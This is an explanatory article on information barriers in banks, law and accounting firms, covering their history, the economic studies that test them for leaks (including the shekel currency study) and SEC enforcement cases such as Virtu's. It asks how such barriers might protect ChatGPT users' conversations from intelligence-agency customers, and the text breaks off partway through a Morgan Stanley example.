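# Information Barriers in AI Companies That Serve Both Private Users and Intelligence Agencies

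## What is an information barrier, and why would an AI company need one?

An information barrier is a set of rules, staffing arrangements, premises and software that keeps information held by one part of a firm from reaching another. The older name is "Chinese wall". Banks have built these barriers since the late 1960s, and law and accounting firms also use them, to keep a client's confidential information from colleagues who could use it against that client. Companies that sell AI assistants to the public while working for intelligence agencies may now have a use for them too.

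A user of OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, might describe symptoms she has mentioned to nobody else, ask whether she has broken the terms of her visa, or plan a trip to a protest. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people ask about health alone every week. OpenAI also recruits staff to bring its models to US intelligence agencies. An undated job posting, OpenAI's *Strategic Delivery Lead, Intelligence Community*, names the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and four other bodies as partners, and says that whoever gets the job will direct engineers and work on site in secure facilities. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) used military records on four AI companies to show that OpenAI is not the only one with such customers.

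This makes it reasonable to ask what would prevent a user's ChatGPT conversations from reaching an intelligence agency, though none of it is evidence that they do.

### The parts of a barrier

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority defines an information barrier in *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls*. A firm with a barrier may withhold what one part of the business knows from the clients of another part, or decline to use it for them, and may let staff in the first part keep it from staff in the second. The barrier therefore protects confidential information from the other part's clients as well as its employees, which matters when one of those clients is an intelligence agency.

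A barrier is different from a use restriction, which is a contract term that limits what a customer may do with a product. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes one such restriction, under which the US Department of War agreed not to intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance. That term does not govern who inside OpenAI may read a ChatGPT conversation.

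The parts of an information barrier are easiest to see in a bank. Suppose a manufacturer hires a bank to help it buy a smaller rival. The rival's shares will jump when the news comes out, so the plan is material non-public information, meaning information not yet public that a reasonable investor would consider important. A few bankers know about the plan. The bank also employs traders, who could make it a lot of money by buying the rival's shares before the news comes out.

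The bankers and the traders therefore sit apart. NASD (1991), then a self-regulatory body for American brokers, set out the minimum elements of a barrier in a memorandum with the New York Stock Exchange. These included physical separation, and separate records and support systems for the departments that hold secrets. Software now provides much of this separation. In 2012, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reported on examinations of 19 brokerage firms. The law firm Proskauer summarized the controls the staff considered effective: deal systems that only approved team members can open, a ban on remote log-ins, and computers that cannot copy files to removable storage.

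Next, the deal team reports the plan to the control room, the compliance group that runs the barrier. This report is sometimes late. *Good Walls, Better Compliance* (Pinedo, 2012) describes firms that would not list a deal until the client had formally engaged them, when the bankers might already have known about it for a while.

If the control room decides that the news is material, it puts the rival on a watch list. Few people see this list, and traders can generally keep buying and selling the rival's shares for their ordinary reasons while compliance staff monitor who trades. In contrast, the bank circulates a restricted list throughout the firm. It limits or forbids trading in the shares on that list, by employees or for its own account, and may not recommend them to customers.

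Adding a company to a restricted list hints that the firm holds confidential information about it. The law professor Poser (1988), in *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?*, recounts the SEC's suggestion that firms list a company at the start of any job likely to bring in confidential information, before they have received any, so that the listing doesn't reveal whether they have it.

Now the bankers want the opinion of an analyst who knows the rival's industry. Even asking him might reveal confidential information, so they bring him over the barrier, a step called wall-crossing, and promptly tell the compliance department. The firm records his name and department, the date, the company concerned and the person who asked for him. From then on, compliance treats him as a temporary member of the banking department, including when it monitors his trades.

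Above-the-wall staff belong to neither side of the barrier. They are the executives, lawyers, and security and compliance people who may see information from both sides because they run the whole firm or police the barrier. This access makes them an obvious weak point. SEC (2012) found that at some of the firms its staff reviewed, a senior executive could see secrets from one unit while overseeing another that could profit from them, with few if any restrictions.

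Compliance staff review trades in the rival's shares by employees and the bank itself throughout the deal, and again once it is public. NASD wanted firms to keep enough records to reconstruct what they had done: the dates of each entry on a list, a contact who could explain it, and the accounts involved in each investigation and its outcome. An employee who trades through an outside broker must have the statements sent to the bank. These records have a large gap because they don't capture conversations. The SEC's examiners found a significant amount of informal, undocumented contact between people who held secrets and people who could trade on them.

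An AI company could copy most of these parts. Its consumer side would hold the conversations, as the bankers hold the information about a deal. Engineers assigned to an agency would work elsewhere and have no credentials for the systems that store conversations. An engineer who had to cross the barrier, for example to trace a fault in software that both sides share, would need approval as a named individual.

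These lists are hard to adapt to an AI company, though. A watch list works because the misuse a bank is looking for is a trade, and trades leave records. If an agency learned from a chat that someone was going to a protest, there would be no trade to look for. The company would have to rely on logs of who opened what, and on the people who read those logs.

### Where the practice came from

The first barrier in American securities law followed a leak at Merrill Lynch, then the world's largest brokerage house. According to Poser, Merrill was preparing to sell bonds for Douglas Aircraft in June 1966 when Douglas told Merrill's underwriting department, in confidence, that it had cut its earnings estimates sharply. The underwriters told the institutional sales department, which told several large customers. Those customers immediately sold their Douglas shares and bet on a further fall. Meanwhile,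 Merrill was buying Douglas stock for other customers without telling them about the cut. Time reported that the SEC's staff put the number of favored customers at 15.

Merrill settled without admitting the charges and agreed to adopt a written policy, according to a release that the SEC dates to November 25, 1968. The policy forbade underwriters to pass on what a client had told them, except to senior executives, the legal department, people working directly on the offering, prospective co-underwriters, and researchers whose views the underwriters needed. These exceptions already allowed for above-the-wall staff and something close to wall-crossing. The SEC said that it could not determine in advance whether the policy would prove adequate, and that avoiding further violations would take stringent measures. In 2011 Merrill agreed to pay $10 million to settle another SEC case, which included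 a charge that brokers had passed customers' orders to the firm's own traders between 2003 and 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrill Lynch to pay $10 million to settle SEC case* (2011).

Barriers spread as firms took on more kinds of business. London is the clearest example, because it had relied on structural separation, which places two activities in separately owned or governed companies. A member of the London Stock Exchange could be a broker, acting for customers, or a dealer, trading for himself, but not both. The exchange abolished that rule on October 27, 1986, so that British firms could grow large enough to compete with foreign ones. By February 1987, banks and other financial groups had bought just over half of the exchange's 200 member firms. Parliament and the regulators accepted barriers as the answer to the resulting conflicts of interest, though Poser thought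 they were relying on barriers too heavily.

Law firms use a type of information barrier called an ethical screen, which isolates a lawyer who holds one client's confidences from a matter adverse to that client. Screens are best suited to large firms, which have enough staff and office space to keep two teams apart. Small firms use them too. In the dispute covered in Legal Futures' *Court of Appeal upholds law firm’s Chinese wall*, an English judge held that a small firm's barrier could be effective, though harder to enforce.

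### Why a firm wants one

A company needs an information barrier partly to protect clients and partly because of a rule of agency law, the law that governs people who act on behalf of others. Because a company can act only through its staff, the law may treat the company as knowing what any employee knows. Poser gives three conditions for this: the employee learned the information in the course of the job, it is relevant to the transaction at hand, and the employee had a duty to pass it on.

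A financial firm's underwriters might learn that a corporate client is in trouble while its brokers, who haven't been told, recommend the client's shares to a retired schoolteacher. The law treats the firm as knowing what its underwriters knew, so it may be liable to her for not warning her. But warning her would have breached its duty of confidentiality to the corporate client. Tuch, in *Financial Conglomerates and Chinese Walls*, calls the two duties incompatible, and without a barrier the only safe course is to turn one of the clients away.

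Whether a barrier protects the firm here depends on the country. In 1974 the brokerage Shearson, Hammill was in almost exactly this position. One side of the firm had bad news about a shipping client while salesmen on the other side recommended the client's shares. Shearson pleaded its barrier as a defense. A federal court in New York refused to dismiss the customer's suit and told Shearson that it had to bear "whatever commercial disadvantage fulfillment of those obligations entails". The parties settled before a higher court answered the question, and in 1980 the SEC allowed barriers as a defense to one specific charge, insider trading around takeover bids. British regulators went much further. Under the FCA's conduct rules, a firm does not count as acting with knowledge if its barrier kept that knowledge from the individuals involved, as long as the firm takes reasonable steps to keep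 the barrier effective and monitors it.

A firm can therefore want a barrier for legal protection, whether or not the barrier stops much information from passing. Poser suspected that at some firms it was "nothing but a convenient fiction aimed at avoiding liability for market abuses".

Courts can reject an information barrier they find inadequate. In *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), the House of Lords stopped the accounting firm KPMG from tracing assets for one client in work that was adverse to a former client. KPMG had set up a barrier for the job, but the judges were not satisfied that it kept the former client's secrets safe. Lord Millett held, in a passage reported in Accountancy Age's *Big Five*, that a barrier has to be an established part of the firm's structure, not one created ad hoc.

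AI companies face less of this pressure. A broker owes a customer an agent's loyalty, and a lawyer owes a client at least as much, but it is far from clear that a chatbot's maker owes its users a similar duty. In Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that the United States has no general-purpose privacy law, and that its health privacy law binds only certain holders of data, such as healthcare providers and insurers. Each AI company largely writes its own rules. These companies still have a real commercial motive to keep users' trust, but no customer can sue over that as Shearson's did.

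### Three different worries

A user of such a company has three things to worry about, and a barrier deals directly with only one of them.

Leakage inside the firm happens when a member of staff on the consumer side passes a conversation to a colleague on the government side, or when a shared database lets the colleague find it directly. Separate teams, access controls and logs exist to prevent this. OpenAI already has some of these protections for its classified work. OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* describes secure facilities, controlled access and inspections. Those measures protect the government's secrets. Protecting users' secrets from the government side is a separate task, though it could use much of the same equipment.

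An information barrier does not prevent compelled disclosure, in which the state serves the company with a warrant or some other legal order. The company's lawyers, who sit above the wall, can collect the data and hand it over without involving any engineer on the government side. In the KPMG case, for example, the firm had moved its work for Prince Jefri to a separate floor with restricted access and told the team to discuss it with nobody. When the lawsuit behind that work ended, the tax authority served KPMG with statutory notices for information about other people named in it. Restricting access to the floor could keep colleagues out, but it could not stop the tax authority from demanding information. Protection against such demands has to come from the law itself or from the company not holding readable data.

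The company may also change its mind, since a barrier is an internal policy that the people who adopted it can amend. When OpenAI introduced its health feature in January 2026, it promised a dedicated space that would isolate health conversations from the rest. The company later renamed the feature and, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, put it inside the main ChatGPT experience instead of a separate workspace. The encryption may be as good as before, but the company changed the design through an ordinary product decision.

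The terms with government customers can change in the same way. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that the Department of War's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services under the company's contract with the department, and that serving them "would require a new agreement". OpenAI and the department could sign one without users' consent. To guard against this, users need a promise that someone outside the company can enforce.

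## Do information barriers in banks stop leaks?

Economists know more about leaks inside banks than inside most other firms, because people can usually profit from a banker's secret only by trading on it, and trades leave records. A researcher who can get those records can look for leaks without reading anyone's email or relying on the bank's own account.

The records suggest that barriers leaked in most of the places where economists looked before about 2013. The most thorough recent study, of currency trading, suggests that one important barrier also leaked until mid-2018, when the SEC tightened its enforcement, and has leaked far less since.

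### How to find a leak in trading records

The basic test is whether one arm of a bank trades unusually well, or unusually heavily, while another arm holds secret information. For example, if a manufacturer plans to buy its rival, and a fund run by the manufacturer's bank buys a lot of the rival's shares a week before the announcement, somebody may have leaked the plan.

But the fund could have bought the shares for honest reasons. Its managers may specialize in the industry and have seen the deal coming, or a rumor may have reached the whole market. A researcher therefore has to estimate what the fund would have done without a leak.

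Difference-in-differences, a common way to make this estimate, compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. In this example, a bank owns a dealer, which trades currency with customers, and a fund, which invests other people's money. One Tuesday the dealer makes an exceptionally large trade, probably because it has learned something valuable. The table gives invented figures for how much the bank's fund traded that day and how much was traded by an unrelated fund that never does business with the dealer.

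| | Usual daily trading | Trading on Tuesday | Rise | Standard deviation | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own fund | $10 million | $16 million | $6 million | $4 million | 1.5 |
| Unrelated fund | $20 million | $24 million | $4 million | $8 million | 0.5 |

The unrelated fund is twice as big, so comparing dollars would be misleading. The last column instead divides each fund's rise in trading by its standard deviation, which measures how much its trading usually varies from day to day. The unrelated fund's trading rose by 0.5 standard deviations without any tip from the dealer, presumably because of Tuesday's news. Trading by the bank's own fund would probably have risen by about that much without a tip too, so a leak might explain the remaining 1.0 of its 1.5 rise. If the bank's fund had traded only $12 million, its rise would also have been 0.5, and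 there would have been no sign of a leak.

The subtraction makes sense only if the two funds would have moved together without Tuesday's trade. Researchers check this by looking at the preceding days. If the bank's fund was already diverging from the unrelated fund on Monday, something other than the trade probably caused the gap.

### The studies that found leaks

Some of the clearest evidence comes from earnings forecasts rather than trades. Bank analysts predict how much a company will earn per share, and once the company reports its earnings, anyone can check how accurate each forecast was. The same banks also lend to companies, and lenders see private information such as financial statements, updated revenue projections and acquisition plans, which the analysts are not supposed to see.

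Martin and Chen (2011), in *Do Bank-Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending Relationships?*, asked whether a bank's analysts became better at predicting a company's earnings after the bank had lent it money. Using data on syndicated loans, which several banks make together, they compared each analyst's accuracy on a borrower with their accuracy on companies that hadn't borrowed, and with the accuracy of analysts outside the bank who followed the same borrower. Relative to these comparisons, the bank's analysts cut their error by about 17% of the average forecast error in the sample, which would be 1.7 cents a share if the average forecast missed by 10 cents.

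The details of the study suggest that the analysts' advantage came from what their bank knew as a lender, rather than from working harder on companies that were important clients. The advantage existed only when the bank was the lead arranger, which organizes a syndicated loan, and not when it had merely contributed money. It was larger for small companies and for companies on which analysts disagreed. It was also concentrated among borrowers with bad news or high credit risk, and in loans with financial covenants, which are a borrower's promises to keep its finances within agreed limits. These are mostly situations in which a lender would know much more than an outsider.

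The study can't show how the information crossed the barrier. A loan officer might have said something over lunch, or an analyst might have had access to a file. A better forecast doesn't necessarily hurt the borrower, but Martin and Chen point out that this kind of spillover could breach the bank's confidentiality agreements and lead to illegal trading.

Other economists looked for trading that followed loans. Massa and Rehman (2008) found signs that mutual funds were using what a bank in the same group had learned about its borrowers. Ivashina and Sun (2011) studied investment institutions that also lend to companies. Those that took part in renegotiating a company's loan later traded its shares and did better on those trades than other managers. This is weaker evidence about barriers, because some of these lenders may not have had much of a barrier.

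Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023) matched German supervisory records of individual trades from 2012 to 2017 with records of who had lent to whom. In the two weeks before good news about a company came out, banks that lent to it tended to buy its shares, and before bad news they tended to sell. They closed these positions soon afterwards. The pattern also appeared before unscheduled news, which even an excellent analyst can't prepare for, so skill is a less convincing explanation.

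A broker can also learn secrets from the orders it handles. When an executive sells shares in her own company, her broker knows before the public does. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes research by Géczy and Yan on more than half a million trades that company insiders made through 15 of Wall Street's largest brokerages between March 1999 and November 2003. Géczy and Yan examined the brokerages' market makers, who post the prices at which they will buy and sell a share. On days when an insider traded through a brokerage, its market maker offered the lowest selling price in the market for about 8.5 minutes longer than its peers did. Its buying prices showed no unusual change.

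Eight and a half minutes is a small effect, and it may have an innocent explanation, because a market maker with a large sell order may cut its price just to fill the order. Géczy and Yan tested this explanation by looking at insiders who have to report their trades but probably don't know anything important. When these insiders made relatively small trades, their firm's market maker behaved much like those at other firms. At least for small trades, the market makers seem to have been responding to information as well as to the size of the order.

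Géczy and Yan also found that, for small trades, the effect vanished if the brokerage's bankers had previously done business with the company. They took this as indirect evidence that the bankers had already told the traders what they knew, so the insider's order added nothing new. This conclusion is harder to accept, because the effect could also vanish if the barrier was working. A firm is more likely to put a banking client on its restricted list, which would make its traders cautious.

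Li, Mukherjee and Sen (2021) found that the advantage reached other parts of the brokerage group. After an insider traded through a brokerage, its analysts forecast the earnings of the insider's company 10% to 20% more accurately than their peers did. Mutual funds in the same group also traded the company's shares more profitably. This advantage persisted after the trade became public, which suggests that the brokerage knew more about the trade than the public filing disclosed.

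*China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) lists eight studies that found violations of information barriers, none of them with data from after 2013. It also lists an exception, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), which looked for violations between investment banks and their affiliated trading desks and found none.

That one result deserves more weight than a count of eight to one implies. Journals may be more likely to publish studies that find leaks than studies that find none. Regulators had also worried longest about the route from bankers to traders, so firms may have guarded it better than the route from loan officers to analysts. Still, the studies that found leaks used different data and covered different parts of the bank, so they are unlikely to all be wrong.

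### The shekel study

Unlike most earlier researchers, Lee and colleagues had a record of nearly every trade in an entire market, with the names of both parties. Their data came from the Bank of Israel and covered trades between the Israeli shekel and other currencies. The December 2024 version of their study used about 20 million trades from January 2019 to March 2024. The data included 7,775 funds and dealers from 46 banking groups.

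Israeli data can be used to study American rules because the information barriers in it belong to international banks, and foreign regulators, chiefly the SEC, enforce them. Israeli law forbids a holding company to own both a dealer and another kind of investment firm, so no Israeli dealer in the sample has a fund in the same group. The banks report their shekel trades to the Bank of Israel, and they have less reason to disguise them because it isn't the agency that might punish them for breaching the barriers.

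The barriers separate each group's dealer from the group's funds. Dealers traded about $2.8 billion a day with outside funds. Over more than five years, they made four trades, worth a total of $5.51, with funds in their own group.

But a ban on trading with each other wouldn't stop a dealer from passing on a tip. To look for tips, the economists picked days when a firm made a trade in the top 0.1% of its own trades by size. Traders generally bet more when they know something valuable, so a leak would be most tempting on these days. The economists then followed other firms' trading from five trading days before the large trade to five days after, and used difference-in-differences to see which firms reacted.

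Suppose Bank A's dealer makes the large trade. The main question is whether Bank A's own fund starts trading more. As in the illustration above, the baseline is an unrelated fund that has never traded with Bank A's dealer.

To test whether their method could detect a leak, the economists also looked at the dealer's regular customers. Earlier research had shown that dealers pass information to funds that often trade with them, so these funds should react to the dealer's large trade. If they didn't, a lack of reaction from Bank A's own fund would be little evidence against a leak. The economists counted only customers that didn't trade with the dealer on the day of the large trade or in the following five days, because trades with the dealer would have raised their volume even without a tip.

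Firms in the same group might also have had no wish to share secrets, in which case the barrier was not what stopped them. To test this, the economists looked at pairs of funds in the same group, which have no barrier between them.

These figures come from the December 2024 version. Each is the extra trading on the day of the large trade, in standard deviations, compared with unrelated firms.

| Who made the large trade | Who might have reacted | Barrier between them? | Extra trading |
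|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Fund in the same group | Yes | None detected (upper bound 0.53) |
| Dealer | Outside fund that is a regular customer | No | 0.76 |
| Fund | Dealer in the same group | Yes | None detected (upper bound 0.082) |
| Fund | Outside dealer that the fund regularly uses | No | 0.182 |
| Fund | Another fund in the same group | No | 1.80 |

In the last row, funds in the same group reacted to each other's large trades more than twice as strongly as a dealer's customers reacted to the dealer's. Affiliated firms seem to share a great deal of information when there is no barrier between them.

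The figure of 1.80 excludes pairs of funds that use the same dealer, because that dealer could have tipped off both. Among pairs that shared a dealer, the figure was 3.15, which shows how much a shared source can distort this kind of measurement.

As a check, they repeated the analysis around small and medium-sized trades, which shouldn't signal valuable information, and found that regular customers didn't react. They also confirmed that the firms they were comparing had been moving together in the days before the large trade.

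To work out which bank owned which fund, the economists used an official US database and obvious names such as "Deutsche Bank Luxembourg". For the remaining firms, they asked ChatGPT and checked each answer by hand. If they had wrongly assigned many funds to a bank, a real leak would look smaller than it was. But the same mistakes would also have made the reaction between funds in the same group look smaller, and the reaction they found was very large.

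### How much could the study have missed?

These figures don't quite support the conclusion Lee and colleagues drew from them, that dealers and funds in the same group "do not share material information".

At the usual 95% confidence level, the data are consistent with affiliated funds reacting by as much as 0.53 standard deviations, about 70% of the estimated reaction of the dealer's regular customers. The estimate for customers is also uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 0.50 to 1.02 (standard error 0.132). The ranges for the two groups therefore overlap slightly, although the best estimates are far apart. A moderate leak across the barrier could have gone unnoticed.

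Only about 1,100 of the 7,775 funds were not independent, which probably helps explain why this estimate is so imprecise.

The evidence on leaks in the other direction, from funds to dealers, is better. The upper bound for these leaks is 0.082. The figure for outside dealers that regularly trade with the fund is 0.182, with a plausible range that starts at about 0.13, so the two ranges don't overlap. But 0.082 is 45% of 0.182, so there could still be a leak almost half as large as the ordinary flow of information between a fund and its regular outside dealers.

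The barrier between dealers and funds looks more effective when compared with the 1.80 for funds that have no barrier between them. This is arguably the right benchmark, since it comes closest to showing what firms in the same group would do if nobody stopped them. By this measure, the barrier seems to block at least 70% of the reaction. The comparison is imperfect because two funds have more in common than a fund and a dealer do, and may find each other's secrets more useful. The economists tried to account for this by splitting the pairs of funds by size and by trading strategy, and found sharing in every category.

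They also analyzed subsets of the data separately, for example hedge funds and other funds, or crises and calmer periods. They detected no leaks in any of these groups. But each group has fewer trades, which makes its estimate less precise, so these extra null results add less reassurance than one might expect from their number.

An average can also hide occasional leaks, even at a rate that would be terrible for a bank's client. Suppose a dealer tipped off its affiliated fund on one in every four of these days, and the fund then reacted as strongly as funds with no barrier do. The average reaction would be a quarter of 1.80, or 0.45. That is below the upper bound of 0.53, so the study could not have ruled out leaks at this rate.

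Some leaks wouldn't raise trading volume. A tip might persuade a fund to cancel a planned purchase. A fund could also act on the tip by trading options, which the economists left out because there were too few trades to analyze, or by trading in another market. Dealers and regular customers presumably use tips in these ways too, so the comparison between groups is still informative. But a fund that was breaking the rules would have more reason to choose a method that was hard to detect.

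### What changed in July 2018

The newest version of the study partly addresses these doubts. Nathan (2026), one of its three authors, posted it in August 2026, and the Journal of Financial Economics accepted it the following month. It adds trades from 2018, bringing the total to 25 million, and the extra months change the findings considerably.

The economists say the SEC tightened enforcement around dealers in July 2018. Before then, dealers shared information with funds in their own group as well as with their regular customers. Afterwards, they stopped sharing it with their own funds but continued sharing it with customers. The economists estimate that strictly enforced barriers eliminated 99.0% of the profits affiliated funds had been making on days when dealers were likely to hold valuable information.

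This is much stronger evidence than the earlier null result, because the same method detects a leak across the barrier when enforcement was looser and none when it was tighter. The method very likely can, then, detect leaks between a dealer and its own funds. The study also measures profits as well as trading, so it depends less on the assumption that a tip will make a fund trade more.

Customers kept reacting after July 2018. They should have stopped too if the shekel market had merely become quieter or dealers had learned fewer secrets.

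The main weakness is that the data start in 2018, which leaves only about six months of looser enforcement to compare with more than five years of tighter enforcement. Exceptionally large trades are rare by definition, so a few unusual ones in early 2018 could strongly influence the result. Other things may also have changed for affiliated funds around the time enforcement tightened.

It isn't obvious why July 2018 was a turning point. JD Supra's *Recent SEC Enforcement Actions* reports that on July 23, 2018, the SEC settled a case against a broker-dealer for failing to maintain and enforce adequate policies against the misuse of confidential information. This may be the event the economists have in mind, or one of several.

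The stricter barriers made prices slower to absorb new information. They also made trading more expensive for other funds, though cheaper for the affiliated funds. Dealers at other banks give worse prices to customers who might know more than they do, so the affiliated funds probably got better prices because they no longer received tips.

The barrier stopped a dealer from tipping off funds in its own group, but it did not stop the dealer from giving information to outside funds in the ordinary course of business. This matters for AI companies because an intelligence agency that buys their services is also an outside customer.

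### Why do the older and newer studies disagree?

The simplest explanation is that the rules became stricter. Regulations written after the 2008 financial crisis require barriers around dealers and investment advisers in banking groups, and a firm can now get into trouble for a weak barrier even if nobody has misused information. All eight older studies that found leaks used data from 2013 or earlier. Lee and colleagues suggest that timing could also explain the findings of Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, whose data cover the years when the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, was being phased in.

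The newest version of the shekel study supports this explanation but also complicates it. By July 2018 most of the new rules had existed for years, and dealers were apparently still tipping off their own funds. If the result is right, a written policy had not been enough, and the SEC's willingness to enforce the rules made the difference.

Earlier evidence hints that regulation can reduce leaks. In 2000, the SEC adopted Regulation FD, which banned companies from giving information to favored investors and analysts before everyone else. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the leakage Géczy and Yan measured slowed afterwards. However, the rule changed what companies could tell outsiders and didn't require brokerages to build better barriers.

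Stricter rules after the financial crisis can't fully explain why some studies find leaks and others don't. Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu found no leaks to trading desks even before those rules existed. Kondor and Pintér (2022) found that, under the newer rules, funds made more money when dealers in the same group did more of their business with well-connected clients. This is what one would expect if the dealers were passing on what those clients told them.

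The studies also covered different markets and barriers. Most of the older ones were about shares, and about information a bank had learned as a lender or broker. A lender may know for weeks that a borrower is in trouble, and many people in the bank may handle the loan during that time. A currency dealer's information is mostly about who is buying and selling, and it loses its value within about a week. It has less time to leak, and probably fewer people know it. A bank could have an excellent barrier between its currency dealers and its funds but a poor one between its loan officers and its analysts.

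National differences may matter too. Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber studied German banks trading German borrowers' shares, and the SEC was not the main regulator of that trading. The banking groups in the shekel study all do business in the United States, and the SEC can penalize them for what they do elsewhere.

Differences in method probably explain less. Many older studies tested whether one part of a bank did better than unconnected outsiders, and expertise or extra attention could produce the same pattern. Comparing a dealer's own funds with its regular customers is a cleaner test. But expertise can't easily explain Martin and Chen's result about lead arrangers or the German banks' trading ahead of unscheduled news. Lee and colleagues also found leaks when they applied their own method to early 2018, so their later null result doesn't show that the older studies were wrong.

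On balance, tighter enforcement is the best explanation for what happened in the shekel market, although the short period before July 2018 makes this less certain. It is less clear that barriers elsewhere in banks improved as much. A study that applied the same method to loans and share trading, using data from after 2018, would do much to settle the question.

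## What makes a bank's barrier hold or fail?

Even before July 2018, regulators wanted the barriers around currency dealers to work, and the customers whose orders the dealers handled presumably did too. Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers*, offered an explanation of why neither group could make sure the barriers worked.

### Why leaks are hard to punish

In one of Tuch's examples, from 2007, the phone company Verizon hired JP Morgan to advise it on buying a smaller company, Rural Cellular. While the bankers worked on the deal in secret, JP Morgan's traders began buying Rural Cellular's shares. The share price jumped 34% when Verizon announced the deal. JP Morgan told The Wall Street Journal that its barrier had held, that the timing was a coincidence, and that it had bought the shares for clients. Regulators said they were investigating but had taken no public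 action by the time Tuch wrote.

JP Morgan may have been telling the truth, but nobody outside the bank could check. A banker can pass on a secret in one sentence, and Tuch points out that any witnesses probably took part in the wrongdoing. Regulators usually have only the trades as evidence, and skill or luck could explain those. The SEC once suspected several firms of leaking customers' orders, spent years examining their data, and closed the investigations without charges. In broader reviews of barriers, regulators mostly looked at written policies instead of using trading records to check whether the policies had worked.

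Clients could in principle punish a bank for leaking their information by taking their business elsewhere. But many clients rarely buy other companies, so their managers have little experience of what can go wrong. Some managers may also be lenient with a bank that has done them personal favors.

Much of the harm also falls on people who aren't the bank's clients and so can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. As in the currency market, traders who fear that others know secrets offer worse prices, and ordinary investors can end up paying for this.

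Users of AI assistants can also expose outsiders of this kind. A user who asks about her brother's expired visa has exposed him, though he may never have used the product.

### Tuch's remedy

Tuch proposed using statistics to look for leaks at each bank. An analyst would take all the bank's trades over a year in companies about which some part of the bank held a client's secrets, and calculate how far those trades beat the market. The analyst would then make three comparisons, each testing an innocent explanation for the result.

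| Comparison | Innocent explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The bank's return on the rest of its portfolio | Its traders are skilled |
| Similar firms' return on the same shares | Something about those companies made their shares easy to profit from |
| The bank's return on the same shares when it held no secrets about them | Its traders happen to understand those companies well |

Suppose the bank beat the market by 5% on companies whose secrets it held, while all three comparisons showed no unusual profit. Tuch argues that a leak would then be the only plausible explanation left.

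Outside experts approved by the regulator would do the calculations using the bank's confidential trading records, and other experts would review their work. The bank would have to publish the results, so clients could avoid firms that seemed to leak. It would also pay a fine if it couldn't explain a suspicious result, for example by showing that clients had ordered the trades.

The fine would have to account for the leaks that regulators miss. If a leak does $10 million of harm and regulators catch one in four, a $10 million fine would cost the bank an average of only $2.5 million per leak. The fine would have to be $40 million for the average cost to equal the harm.

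Tuch acknowledges several limits. The test can suggest that a bank leaks repeatedly, but not that it leaked in a particular deal. It works only where outsiders can establish when the bank learned a secret, as with merger advice and loans. Banks might manipulate the data, and experts hired by each side might disagree about how to interpret it.

The three comparisons could also make an honest bank look guilty if its traders were unusually good at guessing which companies would receive takeover bids. They would do well in companies their own bankers were secretly working on, because bids for those companies were coming. They would have done nothing special in the same shares a year earlier, and less talented rivals wouldn't match them. Their skill should show up in the rest of the portfolio, but thousands of ordinary trades might hide it. The bank therefore needs a chance to rebut the result,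 for example by showing that its traders did equally well on takeovers its bankers knew nothing about.

### The duty to keep a barrier working

Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires brokers and dealers to establish, maintain and enforce written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent the misuse of material non-public information. A firm can break this law by having no policy or by failing to enforce a good one, so the regulator doesn't need to prove that anyone misused the information.

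Lee and colleagues trace the current wave of enforcement to July 2018, when Mizuho Securities paid the SEC $1.25 million, partly for failing to maintain barriers between trading desks. They call it the landmark case, so it probably explains the change in their shekel data that month. The sum was tiny for a large bank, so if the case did change how dealers behaved, it was presumably because they feared more cases like it.

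### Virtu's customer database

Virtu, an American trading firm, carried out orders for large institutions and also traded for its own profit. It told customers that it kept the two businesses apart. The SEC (2023) alleged in a lawsuit that from January 2018 to early April 2019, practically anyone at the firm could open a database of customers' completed trades with either of two generic usernames and passwords, which staff knew and shared widely.

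Information about completed trades can be used against a client who is still trading. A pension fund selling a very large holding may spread the sale over several days. A trader who sees the first day's sales can guess that more are coming and sell before the fund sells the rest, which pushes down the price the fund receives.

According to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles SEC Charges Over Customer Information Access Failures*, the SEC also alleged that Virtu knew its traders had access, and that it increased the number of people who could log in at once instead of restricting access. The SEC alleged that Virtu misled customers who had asked how it handled this data, in some cases by saying that only employees who needed the data could see it.

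Virtu Financial (2023) replied that the access was "hypothetical" and that the more than 30,000 documents it had given the SEC contained no evidence of misuse. It pointed out that it had told the SEC about the problem itself, during a routine examination in 2019. By its account, the gap arose while it was moving an acquired company's records into a shared database.

The reply about misuse is weaker than it sounds. Investment Executive reports the SEC's allegation that Virtu did not track who opened the data and so could not determine whether its traders had used it. If the allegation is right, we would expect Virtu to have no evidence of misuse even if traders had looked at the data.

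In August 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case. Lawyers for both sides agreed at the hearing that there was no directly relevant precedent on Section 15(g), according to the National Law Review. Virtu then settled, so the court never decided how weak a barrier has to be before it breaks the law. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), Virtu's brokerage paid $2.5 million and accepted an order not to violate Section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims, including the claim that Virtu had misled customers.

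Virtu allegedly lacked ordinary access controls. Giving each employee a personal account and opening the database only to those who needed it could have kept the firm's traders out. A log of every visit could also have let the firm show customers that it had kept them out. The case also suggests that merging two databases can remove a barrier that worked in both.

### Morgan Stanley's block trades

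Better passwords would not have prevented the leaks at Morgan Stanley, because the man responsible was supposed to have the information.

Pawan Passi ran the desk that bought and resold investors' blocks, which are very large holdings of a company's shares. The seller needs secrecy because if other traders hear that millions of shares are about to reach the market, they sell first and the price falls. The bank also takes a risk, because it may not find enough buyers.

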